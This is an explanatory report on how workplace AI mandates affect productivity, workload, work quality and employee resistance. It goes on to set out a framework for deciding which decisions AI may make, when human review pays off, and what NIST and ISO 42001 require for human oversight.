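Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human work at each stage, such as reviewing and testing, that AI hasn't sped up. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. If the previous stage grows by a factor x while human effort stays the same, then with the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the next stage grows by

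(0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In the model, however much output grows at one stage, output at the next can't grow by more than 59%. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, from which the model gives a multiplier of 1.54 at the next stage and, after five stages, 1.09 for releases. The measured multiplier for releases is 1.10, but this close match doesn't prove the model right, because Demirer and colleagues chose its values to fit these results.

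If the same formula held at the company that doubled its pull requests, and AI gave no help beyond that stage, a 2.09-fold rise in pull requests would yield about 26% more releases, which come two stages later. The company also used AI for review, which could raise the figure. Letting more code through without human review could also raise output, but part of the gain would then come from removing a check.

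A count of releases can understate output if each release now contains more. The app stores offer a partial test. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The result may not apply to software that companies build for their own use, which never appears in these stores.

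In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer told Eastwood that employers should find where staff lose the most time and move people to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. A target for the number of pull requests gives staff a reason to focus on the earlier stages instead. An engineer who spends a morning reviewing a colleague's difficult change adds nothing to their own count. They could have used that time to open two more pull requests with AI, which someone else would then have to review.

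## Workload, quality and resistance under pressure to use AI

Researchers have to ask staff or watch them work to find out whether they worked through lunch to reach a target or stopped caring about the result, because usage logs and output figures can't show either. But people misremember, and several of the best-known surveys come from companies that sell remedies for the problems the surveys report.

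### Workslop

Workslop is AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to repair it. The word comes from a September 2025 article in Harvard Business Review by researchers at the Stanford Social Media Lab and BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees, and 41% could recall a specific piece of workslop that had affected their work.

*Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), a follow-up in the same magazine, looks at the senders. Of those asked, 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality, and one in ten said half or more of it was. The article has no equivalent figure for work produced without AI, so the survey can't show that AI has made office work worse overall.

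Platformer cites a CNBC report that about 40% of workslop comes from peers and at least 16% from people higher up.

The same research produced a widely repeated cost estimate, which Investing News Network's *AI's Human Factor* (2026) gives as $186 per employee per month, or $9 million for every 10,000 employees. These figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 41% who receive workslop, since 4,100 people at $186 a month comes to about $9.1 million a year. Averaged over all staff, the cost is about $76 per person per month. The estimate includes the time recipients said they spent making sense of the work and redoing it, but doesn't subtract the time senders saved. Suppose a manager saves 50 minutes by having AI write a report, and four colleagues each lose 20 minutes to it. The company loses 30 minutes overall, but it would have gained ten if each colleague had lost only ten minutes.

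Niederhoffer and colleagues call workslop a management failure caused by vague AI mandates and overloaded teams. In their survey, 41% of employees said that leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. People who sent workslop mostly said they were stretched too thin. One company president described being told to "use it everywhere every day" when the team had no area where using AI would count as a success.

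This explanation is plausible, because a mandate rewards the sender for using AI while the recipient has to fix the work. But the article doesn't report whether people with vague instructions sent more workslop than others, so the claim about mandates rests largely on what respondents believed about their own workplaces.

The other results are correlations from a single survey, though the article describes some of them as effects. People who felt competent and in control of AI tools were half as likely to create workslop, and trust in the team "reduced workslop by 61%". Trust might make people more careful, but receiving workslop also damages trust, so the influence could run either way. Robichaux is BetterUp's chief executive and Niederhoffer its chief scientist, and building employees' confidence and trust is close to what the company sells. Independent researchers should repeat the survey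 before an employer relies on the 61% figure.

Recipients' opinions are also an imperfect measure of quality. About half of those surveyed saw a colleague as less creative, capable and reliable after receiving workslop. In separate experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, supervisors knew whether an employee had used AI and decided whether to trust the employee's report, without judging its quality. They trusted it 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% when they had (Tangermann, 2026, *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*). Some of what people call workslop may therefore be decent work that they distrust because AI helped to write it.

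Some chief executives have lost patience with AI-written text. Tangermann describes one at a recruiting company who banned AI-written messages from internal communication because staff sent her so many.

### More work without a mandate

AI can add to people's workload even at a company that doesn't require its use, which suggests that mandates aren't the main cause. From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Maggie Ye studied an American technology firm with about 200 employees, which paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. They observed staff in person two days a week, followed internal messages, and held more than 40 in-depth interviews. Their Harvard Business Review article, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reports that employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and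 worked during more hours of the day.

People took on more work because AI made unfamiliar tasks seem possible. For example, product managers and designers began writing code, which engineers then had to correct. Engineers also had to coach these colleagues and finish their half-complete pull requests. Much of this help took place in chat threads or at someone's desk, so productivity dashboards would not count it.

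Work also spread into breaks. Employees sent prompts at lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks, so that the AI could carry on without them. Prompting felt more like chatting than working, and some realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them. Many also kept several jobs going at once, with AI agents running in the background, and had to keep checking the results. As people worked faster, everyone came to expect faster work. One engineer had thought AI would save time, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

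The company didn't require staff to use AI, so AI can intensify work without a mandate. But the study had no comparison company with a mandate, so it can't show how much one would add. It also had no comparison group without AI, and a small technology firm might have had a busier year anyway. Employees were still under some pressure even without a mandate, because they could see how fast their colleagues were working.

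How much work a mandate is likely to add depends on its form. A usage quota adds little directly, because filler queries are quick to type, whereas the habits that Ranganathan and Ye observed could fill every lunch break. An output target can add much more, because it fixes how much people must produce regardless of how much the tool helps. Suppose AI lets an engineer produce 1.46 times as much, the estimate that He and colleagues preferred for the software company with the doubling target. To double output, the engineer must still produce 37% more than that, through longer hours, lighter checking or some other change. Someone with a usage quota also can't stop using AI for a week when they notice it is wearing them out, as a voluntary user could.

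Other evidence links heavier AI use with more work. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, analysed a survey of 2,257 employees. Those who said AI had added to their tasks and responsibilities used it more often and had used it for longer. The survey doesn't show whether AI brought the extra tasks or people with too many tasks turned to AI. Most of the researchers work for technology companies, but they state that their results are associations.

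In a report hosted by the workplace-AI company Glean, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues call the labour of making AI usable "botsitting". Of the digital workers they surveyed, 75% said that AI made them more productive, and workers estimated that it saved them roughly 11 hours a week. Only 13% said that their organisation was performing significantly better. Hinds and colleagues argue that botsitting absorbs the gains. It may absorb some, but workers could easily be overestimating the time saved, since 11 hours is more than a quarter of a 40-hour week. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because any productivity gain counts towards the 75% but only significantly better performance counts towards the 13%.

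### Early gains and later disengagement

In November 2026, the Washington Post reported on research by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford, Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth College. The research suggests that mandates may raise productivity in the short term but later leave employees feeling devalued and disengaged. Staff then find ways to "mindlessly check the box", according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes the researchers' methods.

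Researchers interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm, all of which had adopted generative AI. Employees in administrative, creative and technical jobs who had to use AI said that it had stripped their work of meaning, and they became less willing to learn. One feared that "whatever I learn today will be outdated by next month". Someone who used AI by choice could have the same fear, so compulsion doesn't explain all of the discouragement.

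Interviews are a good way to learn how people experience a requirement to use AI, but establishing that productivity rose and then fell takes repeated measurements of the same people's work, ideally compared with the work of similar people who have no requirement.

The team also spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm that did similar work and had similar pay and promotion structures. Paralegals in both had the same licence for an AI tool that drafted contracts. One manager presented it as a way to work faster, and that manager's paralegals used it only for their existing tasks. The other manager asked paralegals which tasks they found most boring and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. These paralegals used the tool 58% more and experimented with it 70% more.

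Besides making a better pitch, the second manager gave the paralegals formal training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned, sessions with the vendor, informal mentoring and time each week to explore. Any of these, or other differences between the two managers, could explain much of the gap. Karunakaran says that without such support, employees recognise the promise of better work as "cheap talk". The comparison also concerns how managers introduced a tool, so it doesn't measure the effect of a mandate.

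In an interview for Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI at work*, Karunakaran said that one wrong contract clause could put paralegals off the tool in the division that valued speed, while paralegals in the other division tried to work out why it had gone wrong. Paralegals who moved on to legal research or client meetings met resistance from junior attorneys, who saw that work as theirs. A manager who promises paralegals more interesting jobs may also have to redesign the attorneys' jobs.

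An experiment gives firmer evidence that some ways of using AI make work feel less meaningful. Yidan Yin and colleagues recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks like those in their jobs. Some wrote without AI, some developed their own ideas with it, and the rest copied and pasted its answers. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, those who pasted felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than those who wrote without AI. Their confidence in their ability and their sense that the work was meaningful both fell by nearly 10%. Those who developed their own ideas with AI felt about the same as those who didn't use it.

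Everyone then did another task without AI, and the losses of confidence and meaning persisted among those who had pasted. They had enjoyed the first task more than the people who wrote by hand, but their satisfaction with the second result was 21% lower. This resembles the early lift and later disappointment in Karunakaran's account, but the whole experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show what happens over a year. It does suggest that employers should worry less about AI use in general than about mandates that push people into pasting, which a tight deadline or a count of finished documents might do.

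National surveys by Gallup, the polling company, suggest that pressure to use AI does not necessarily reduce employees' engagement, which Gallup defines as their involvement in and enthusiasm for their work. HR Dive reports that in 2026 Gallup found 48% of employees engaged among those whose managers actively supported the team's use of AI, and 30% among the rest. The share was 53% where people also used AI often and their employer had a clear plan for it. Good managers probably raise engagement whatever tools their teams use, so AI may account for little of the difference.

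Overall employee engagement in the United States fell below 30% in October, for the first time in 15 years. Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, emphasises that fewer employees know what their employer expects of them or feel that someone at work cares about them.

Fear of layoffs may do more damage than the requirement to use AI. Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor, a site for rating employers. Inc. Russia reports that employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after their companies announced AI-related job cuts. That timing is better evidence than a single survey, and it fits the experiment in which a video about displacement made managers less willing to adopt AI. Ma and colleagues also found that employees' attitudes to AI predicted how productive a company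 was with it, while executives' optimism on calls with investors didn't. But employees may like AI more where it works, and people who post reviews aren't typical of all staff.

### How much say employees have

Most American employees have less influence over new technology at work than they think they should, according to Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*. The report draws on a nationally representative survey of more than 18,000 workers, conducted for a project with Jobs for the Future, a non-profit organisation, and other partners. In the survey, 12% of employees said they had a lot of influence and 25% said they had some, while 71% thought that they and their coworkers should have at least some. Gallup compared each person's two answers and found that 55% had less influence than they wanted. The equivalent figures were 69% for pay and 48% for working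 conditions.

The question covers any new technology, including cameras and scheduling software. Jobs for the Future asked about AI in a separate survey of 3,020 people in late 2025, and 56% of workers said their employer had not consulted them about how AI is used in their work, according to its announcement, *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (Jobs for the Future, 2026). Some of these workers may have had little or no AI in their work to be consulted about. In a 2026 survey by Gallup and Jobs for the Future, 54% of employees had never used AI at work, according to *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026).

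Employees with a lot of influence over technology were much more likely to be highly satisfied with their jobs than those with none (58% against 24%). But people with influence over technology tend to have better jobs in other ways, and Peck (2026) notes in *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* that AI use is also more common in better jobs. Someone with good pay, a predictable schedule and a respectful manager would probably be satisfied even without a say in which AI tools the company buys, so these figures don't show that consulting staff about AI will double satisfaction.

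Apart from any legal right staff have to be consulted, the better argument for asking them is that they know the work. The law-firm manager who asked paralegals about their dullest tasks learned where to try the tool first. An employer can't learn that from a usage count, and staff who had no part in choosing a tool have little reason to volunteer the information.

Employers have been demanding more AI use while fewer workers feel prepared for it. Jobs for the Future found that 36% of workers said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI, down from 45% a year earlier.

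### Avoidance and sabotage

Two surveys have encouraged the belief that staff are rebelling against AI. WalkMe sells software that guides employees through other programs, so it benefits if employers worry that staff aren't using the tools they paid for. Its 2026 survey of 3,750 workers in several countries found that 54% bypassed their company's AI tools in a month and 33% hadn't used AI at all. Writer, the AI company whose chief executive defends counting AI use, ran the other survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. It found that 31% of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI rollout, rising to 41% among millennials and Generation Z.

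Bypassing an AI tool is weak evidence that an employee is resisting AI. An accountant who knows that a calculation takes two minutes by hand may sensibly skip the chatbot, and a developer may prefer a better AI model to the approved one. An employer would want to stop the developer from pasting confidential code into an outside service, but the developer is still using AI.

Estimates of how many people don't use AI also depend heavily on who is surveyed. The share was 13% among the digital workers Hinds and colleagues surveyed, 33% in WalkMe's sample and 54% in the survey by Gallup and Jobs for the Future. A cleaner or a bus driver may have no reason to use a chatbot, so even the 54% figure is weak evidence of defiance. LatestLY reports that Gallup surveyed a random sample of 23,717 employed adults in February 2026. Many of those who didn't use AI preferred to work without it, had ethical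 objections or worried about data privacy, according to Sanders (2026). These people may resist a mandate, but many will say so openly if asked.

"Sabotage" is an even looser word. It could mean refusing to use AI, skipping training, using an unapproved tool, or deliberately doing bad work to discredit the technology. Only the last is sabotage in the ordinary sense. If a survey counts the use of unapproved tools as sabotage, it will include some of the company's keenest AI users, which might help explain why the figures are higher among the young. The meaning also shifts in Korn Ferry's *The One AI Holdout* (2026), which describes resistance that may amount to "subtle acts of sabotage", then cites a survey in which 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admitted to "pushing back". Pushing back also includes telling a manager that the tool is bad at the job.

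Observed behaviour suggests that resistance is quieter. The clearest evidence of evasion is still the filler in the medical-device company's query log. Katherine Kellogg of MIT, Batia Wiesenfeld of New York University and Karunakaran saw another form of evasion in a two-year study of an academic medical centre and a corporate law firm. Both organisations gave staff secure AI tools and initial training, and encouraged them to develop applications that the whole organisation could use. This took a lot of trial and error on top of their normal jobs. At the law firm, more than 80% of the experts taking part eventually dropped out, and only three applications remain in use, compared with 141 at the medical centre.

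MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) reports that the law firm's staff withdrew as the extra work mounted, rather than refusing to take part. The medical centre had counted such work in job descriptions, reviews and promotions, and had provided continuing training and technical help. Two organisations in different professions will differ in many other ways, so the gap between 3 and 141 doesn't measure the effect of support. The law firm's experience does show that a manager could mistake exhaustion for hostility. Threatening people who have run out of time would probably make more of them drop out.

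### Ranking the claims

From strongest evidence to weakest, the main claims are:

1. **Most American employees want more say over new technology than they have.** A large representative survey asked them directly, and the claim doesn't depend on any theory of cause.
2. **Pasting in AI's answers makes people feel less ownership of their work.** An experiment supports this, but only for short writing tasks.
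3. **Poor AI-made work is common in offices.** Many people admit to sending it, which they have little reason to invent, though the exact share is uncertain.
4. **AI can intensify work without a mandate.** Researchers watched this happen for eight months, but at a single firm.
5. **Staff use AI more when a manager offers better work and time to learn.** The evidence comes mainly from two divisions of one law firm.
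6. **Mandates bring early gains and later disengagement.** Interviews make the later disengagement credible, but they can't establish the sequence.
7. **Vague mandates cause workslop.** This rests largely on respondents' explanations, in a survey by a company that sells a remedy.
8. **About three in ten employees sabotage AI.** The figure can't guide policy unless the survey separates deliberate damage from ordinary reluctance.

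## Deciding which decisions AI may make

Staff who must use AI need to know which decisions have to stay with people. Otherwise a claims officer who must handle twice as many files will settle the question alone, in a hurry, one file at a time. Managers can settle it in advance in five steps:

1. List the decisions the organisation makes, whether or not AI plays a part in them yet.
2. Rate each one by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could find and correct it.
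3. Assign a degree of delegation, from "AI informs" to "AI acts alone".
4. Name the person who answers for the decision.
5. Write down what would make the organisation withdraw the delegation.

The list should contain decisions rather than AI systems, because a single chatbot may influence twenty decisions of different importance. Paying a claim and refusing it should be separate entries, since a mistaken payment costs the insurer money but a mistaken refusal can leave a claimant without treatment. The list should also include earlier steps that can largely determine the outcome, such as what a summary leaves out or which ten files the officer reads.

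### Rating a decision

Estimates of possible harm should include harm to people outside the organisation. An insurer that counts only its own losses will rate a wrongly refused claim as minor, because the claimant suffers most of the harm.

The next criterion is whether a decision can be reversed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. The criterion applies to the consequences of an action as well as the action itself. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim a month later, but by then the claimant may have cancelled an operation.

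Nobody can reverse an error they haven't noticed, so the rating should also record whether errors get noticed. Claimants complain about refusals but rarely about overpayments. A lender sees which borrowers default but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. When errors go unnoticed, the organisation can't measure the AI's error rate, so it can't know whether the system is accurate enough to act alone.

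High volume makes careful human review expensive and may also make it worse. In the slides *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) raised the possibility that people's judgement deteriorates as they monitor more situations, which would leave the machine with real authority over some of them. A system that handles thousands of cases can also repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it. But high volume quickly produces enough results to measure the error rate.

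The last criterion is whether the person affected has a claim to a human judgement even if AI would be more accurate. That depends on arguments about accountability and respect, which come later in this section.

Managers shouldn't average these ratings, because several mild ones can hide a serious one. Suppose a company rates deleting a customer database from 1 to 5 on each factor, where 5 is worst. It gives 5 for harm, 5 for reversibility and 1 for each of the other three factors. The average is 2.6, which looks moderate, although nobody should let AI do this alone. It is safer to let the worst ratings limit how much the company delegates to AI.

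Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, used a similar method on its own IT helpdesk, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent now resolves 60% of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

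The case study gives no error rates, and Dayos's rating of password resets as fully reversible looks doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't recover any data the impostor copied.

### Assigning and withdrawing authority

AI can reasonably act alone, with someone checking a sample of its decisions, when mistakes are minor, visible and reversible. When a mistake would be severe and permanent, AI should at most recommend. For decisions in between, AI can act unless a person vetoes it, but only if an unchecked action would do little harm, as with a reminder letter. IMDA suggests denying an agent's action by default when its human supervisors are unreachable, which in effect rules out relying on a veto for anything sensitive.

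The person who answers for a decision needs the power, time and information to change it. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) contains a good test: before releasing AI-assisted work, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this." An officer who signs 100 claims but reads only ten couldn't say that about the other ninety. The manager who chose the system and set the workload should answer for those. The organisation should also have a procedure for when a person and the AI disagree. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for designing work with AI, treats such a procedure as one sign of how much authority workers really have.

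Conditions for withdrawal are easiest to agree on before the system goes live, when nobody yet depends on the time it saves. A single severe error or a new version of the vendor's model might be enough to trigger withdrawal. A rise in workload that leaves reviewers too little time to read should also be a trigger. An output target can cause such a rise, so managers who set one should rate the affected decisions again.

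Setting an error-rate trigger takes some arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system normally gets 2% of decisions wrong and a supervisor rechecks 200 random decisions a month. On average, four will be wrong. If the company withdraws the AI's authority to decide when the supervisor finds nine or more errors, chance alone will trigger the rule in about one month in 50. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the rule has about a 41% chance of triggering in any one month and a 79% chance within three months. A lower threshold would react sooner but cause more false alarms.

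*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting the AI's authority continuously as evidence arrives instead of fixing it in advance. This uses the evidence more fully, but staff may struggle to know which decisions are theirs on a given day.

### When human review pays

Adding a human reviewer is worthwhile if the errors they prevent cost more than the errors they introduce plus their time. Let a be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, and d the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Reviewers also spoil some correct outputs. Let f be the number they spoil as a share of all outputs, L the average loss per error and c the cost of one review. Review then prevents ad errors per output and adds f, so it pays when

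(ad − f)L > c

In an invented example, a is 2%, f is 0.2%, L is 5,000 and c is 10. The AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches 60% of them corrects 120 and spoils 20 correct outputs, which leaves 100 fewer errors. The benefit is 50 per decision, five times the cost of the review. A reviewer who catches 15% corrects only 30 and also spoils 20, so the benefit is 5 per decision, half the cost of the review. The break-even catch rate is 20%.

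An employer therefore needs to estimate the catch rate to know whether review is worthwhile, for example by planting known errors among the files. The result also depends on whose losses L includes. If the insurer bears only 300 of the 5,000 that a wrong refusal costs, even the better reviewer brings it a benefit of only 3 per decision. The insurer would then save money by dropping the review, at the claimants' expense.

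A poor reviewer can still be useful if they review only the riskiest cases. Suppose that half of the 200 errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the files. In those 1,000 files, the reviewer with the 15% catch rate corrects 15 errors and spoils two outputs, a benefit of 65 per file. In the other 9,000, the same reviewer corrects 15 errors and spoils 18 outputs, so the review does more harm than good even if it costs nothing.

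Reviewing every case also becomes less worthwhile as AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the reviewer with the 60% catch rate corrects 30 errors in 10,000 decisions and still changes 20 correct decisions to wrong ones. The benefit falls to 5 per decision, which is less than the review costs.

### Why better AI can weaken attention

In practice, the reviewer may get worse at reviewing. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to a firm with an employee and an AI system. The firm first gives one of them the final say. The employee then chooses how much effort to put into learning about the options, and the one without the final say can report its findings.

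E is now the chance that the AI, rather than a boss, identifies the firm's best option, and e is still the employee's chance of learning about the options, which rises with effort. The employee's favourite option again gives the firm a fraction α of what the firm's own favourite would, and the firm's favourite gives the employee a fraction β of what the employee's own would. In the paper's simplest case, the employee does best to choose

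e = 1 − βE when the employee has the final say

e = 1 − E when the AI has the final say

Employees put less effort into finding things out for themselves as the AI improves, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel". Effort usually falls less when the employee has the final say. When the AI decides, the employee's knowledge matters only if the AI has found nothing, which happens less often with a better AI. When the employee decides, what they learn always counts, but they lose less by not knowing as the AI improves because they can fall back on its suggestion.

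Suppose that the firm's favourite option is worth 100 to it, α is 0.8 and β is 0.5. The paper's equations then give these results:

| Chance that the AI finds the best option | e if the employee decides | Value to the firm | e if the AI decides | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 72.5 | 0.50 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 84.5 | 0.10 | 90.8 |

An AI that finds the answer half the time leaves the firm worse off than no AI at all, because the employee's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. With such an AI, the employee should keep the final say. An AI that finds the answer nine times in ten should have it, even though the employee then does almost nothing. The example flatters people, since the employee always learns the answer when there is no AI. (The working paper later inverts the ratio of the two effort levels in a shortcut that would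 favour the AI here, so the table uses its original equations.)

Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI that a firm might want:

- **Replacement AI** is good enough to hold authority, and the firm gains from every improvement.
- **Augmentation AI** supports a person who decides. The firm gains from improvements because the person's effort barely responds to them.
- **Unreliable AI** holds authority, but the firm deliberately keeps it less reliable than it could be so that people stay alert.
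- **Antagonistic AI** makes suggestions that the employee dislikes, so the employee works harder to avoid needing them.

Deliberately weakening an AI system would be hard to defend to a claimant harmed by the resulting errors. A better response is to give reviewers more reason to pay attention. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs. An insurer could reward officers for the errors they find instead of the number of files they close.

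The model is theoretical, and its basic version assumes that the AI either finds the best option or recommends nothing. A language model can confidently recommend a bad option, so an attentive person is worth more than the theory implies. The model also assumes that the employee has a personal stake in which option the firm chooses. A claims officer may have none, and could lose interest even faster. An employer that doubts anyone would stay alert in a reviewing job shouldn't count the reviewer as a safeguard when deciding how much to delegate.

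### Reserving decisions whatever the accuracy

In the formula for review, human judgement has value only for the errors it prevents. Two arguments for keeping some decisions with people would still apply if AI made fewer errors than any person.

The argument from accountability is that somebody should be able to explain a serious decision, respond to questions about it and face consequences if they were careless. An AI system can generate an explanation, but it can't lose its job or its professional licence. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that organisational rules can give a machine's outputs authority while responsibility stays with the people who set up, run and oversee the arrangement. If none of those people looked at the case, a person harmed by the decision may find that several managers are responsible for the system but nobody can explain the decision.

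When a decision applies a general rule to many similar cases, it may be enough for someone to answer for the system rather than for each decision. An executive who approved a lending rule can defend it, and can be dismissed over it, without having seen any particular application. A signature on every decision may even make accountability worse, by shifting the blame to a junior officer who had no time to read the file. The argument for answering only for the system is weaker when a decision depends on facts that no rule anticipated, because only someone who considered those facts can explain why they did or didn't matter.

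The argument from respect is about how an organisation should treat the person affected by a decision. Someone who may lose their job can reasonably want to put their side to a person who knows what losing a job means and could be persuaded. A decision by machine denies them that, even if it is correct. In *Evolving AI based automation*, Galetta and Hofmann (2023) make a related argument that EU legal principles require public bodies to give detailed reasons for automated decisions. But this duty doesn't establish that a person must decide, since AI can generate reasons too.

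One objection to the argument from respect is that a wrong decision also fails to respect the employee, and usually does more harm than letting AI decide. Suppose 1,000 innocent employees are accused, and AI would dismiss 20 of them while managers would dismiss 50. If managers kept the decision, 30 more people would lose their jobs for a principle that many of them would gladly have given up. Managers who are prejudiced or barely listen also show employees little respect.

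A partial answer is to let the affected people choose whether a person or an AI decides, since the respect shown by a human decision is for their benefit. For the choice to be real, those who ask for a person shouldn't have to wait months or get someone who merely confirms the AI's answer. A manager can also hear an employee in person and then consult the AI's analysis of the evidence, which may preserve some of the AI's accuracy.

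### A dismissal, a loan refusal and a software release

A dismissal does severe harm that is hard to undo, and the decision depends on individual circumstances. Dismissals are also rare enough for a manager to spend a day on each. AI should therefore gather the records, and a manager should hear the employee and decide. If the employer also wants an AI recommendation, the manager should see it only after forming a view, so that the hearing can still affect the result. IMDA describes recruitment software from X0PA that similarly requires human approval for shortlisting and final selection.

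Lenders refuse many loans, mostly by general rules, so an executive can answer for the rules. For a small loan, clear reasons and a prompt review by a person who has the power to reverse the refusal would probably satisfy the argument from respect. A mortgage refusal can deprive a family of a home, which is a good reason for a person to decide from the start. The law may require more in either case. The main practical difficulty is detecting wrongful refusals. A lender can find some by granting a few randomly chosen small loans that the AI would have narrowly refused, then seeing how many borrowers repay. Some banks are more cautious. Bank of Singapore uses AI agents to draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth but doesn't let them make credit decisions, according to IMDA.

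No one is owed a personal judgement about an ordinary software release, so the argument from respect hardly applies. Someone must still be accountable, but that person can answer for the release process without reading every line of code. How much to delegate to AI should therefore depend mainly on how much harm a release could do and how easily it can be reversed. Meta lets its RADAR system merge low-risk code changes without human review, whereas Dayos keeps its agent away from all releases to live systems. Both policies could be sensible, because releases differ too much in harm and reversibility for a single rating to fit them all.

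The resulting entries might look like this:

| Decision | Most that AI may do | Who answers for it | Reason to withdraw or tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing an employee | Inform | The manager who holds the hearing | The manager can't give reasons without citing the AI |
| Refusing a small loan | Act alone where lawful, with reconsideration on request | The executive who approved the rule | Too many test borrowers repay |
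| Refusing a mortgage | Recommend | The loan officer | Officers no longer have time to read the files |
| Correcting text on a website | Act alone | The product manager | Repeated faults |
| Releasing code that deletes customer data | Recommend | The engineer who approves the release | Any unexplained loss of data |

### What NIST and ISO 42001 require

Two widely used frameworks cover many of the same topics, but both leave the organisation to choose which decisions AI may make. *AI RMF Core* (2023) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary framework for managing AI risks. ISO 42001, published as *Information technology* (2023), is an international standard for managing AI. Independent bodies certify organisations against it, and it became a European standard without changes in March 2026.

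| Step | NIST | ISO |
|---|---|---|
| List the decisions | Keep an inventory of AI systems | Consider the intended purpose of each AI system |
| Rate them | Examine the costs of AI errors, including non-monetary ones | Assess the effects on individuals, groups and society |
| Assign a degree of delegation | Define the roles of people and AI, and document human oversight | Document the role of people, including their ability to oversee the system |
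| Name who answers | Document roles, with executives responsible for decisions about risk | Top management assigns responsibilities |
| Withdraw | Assign responsibility for switching off systems that don't perform as intended | Reassess the intended use if a system misses its performance criteria |

The largest difference is in the first step, since an inventory of AI systems can miss a decision that staff have begun to make with a general-purpose chatbot. NIST's accompanying playbook comes closer by telling organisations to identify whether an application will support or replace human decision-making. Neither framework sets a scale of delegation, a minimum catch rate or a list of decisions that people must make. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls ISO 42001 "light on detail". Organisations may also leave out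 some of the standard's listed controls if they justify doing so. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process for managing AI, but not that it has set the right limits on which decisions AI may make.

ISO 42001 is more specific about ratings. India's edition, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), advises that organisations should consider whether a system affects people's "legal position or life opportunities". A significant change in how automated a system is can also be grounds for a new assessment. An employer could adopt that rule and require the decision to be rated again before anyone moves a claims system from "AI recommends" to "AI acts unless vetoed".

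NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which carries a notice that a July 2025 White House plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics is central to human oversight, but other parts of the framework may change too.

Both frameworks also contain safeguards that the five steps lack. NIST's framework includes a way for affected people to appeal against a system's results, which would reveal some hidden errors. ISO 42001 includes a channel for staff to report concerns about AI, anonymously if necessary, with protection from reprisals. An officer who thinks the claims system is refusing too many people would need that protection under an AI mandate, because they may worry that complaining will look like resistance to AI.

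## Making human review effective

Requiring a person to check an AI system's decisions achieves little if that person can't find the errors or can't act on them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites earlier research on four things a reviewer must have: the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the case, the self-control to stay attentive, and the intention to do the job well.

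### Why a required check can fail

Automation bias is the best-studied cause. It can lead a claims officer to accept a refusal that the medical records contradict, or to overlook a suspicious claim because the system didn't flag it. Green (2022) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were, although the police weren't required to follow the system. Green also cites evidence that experts are susceptible to automation bias and that training reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

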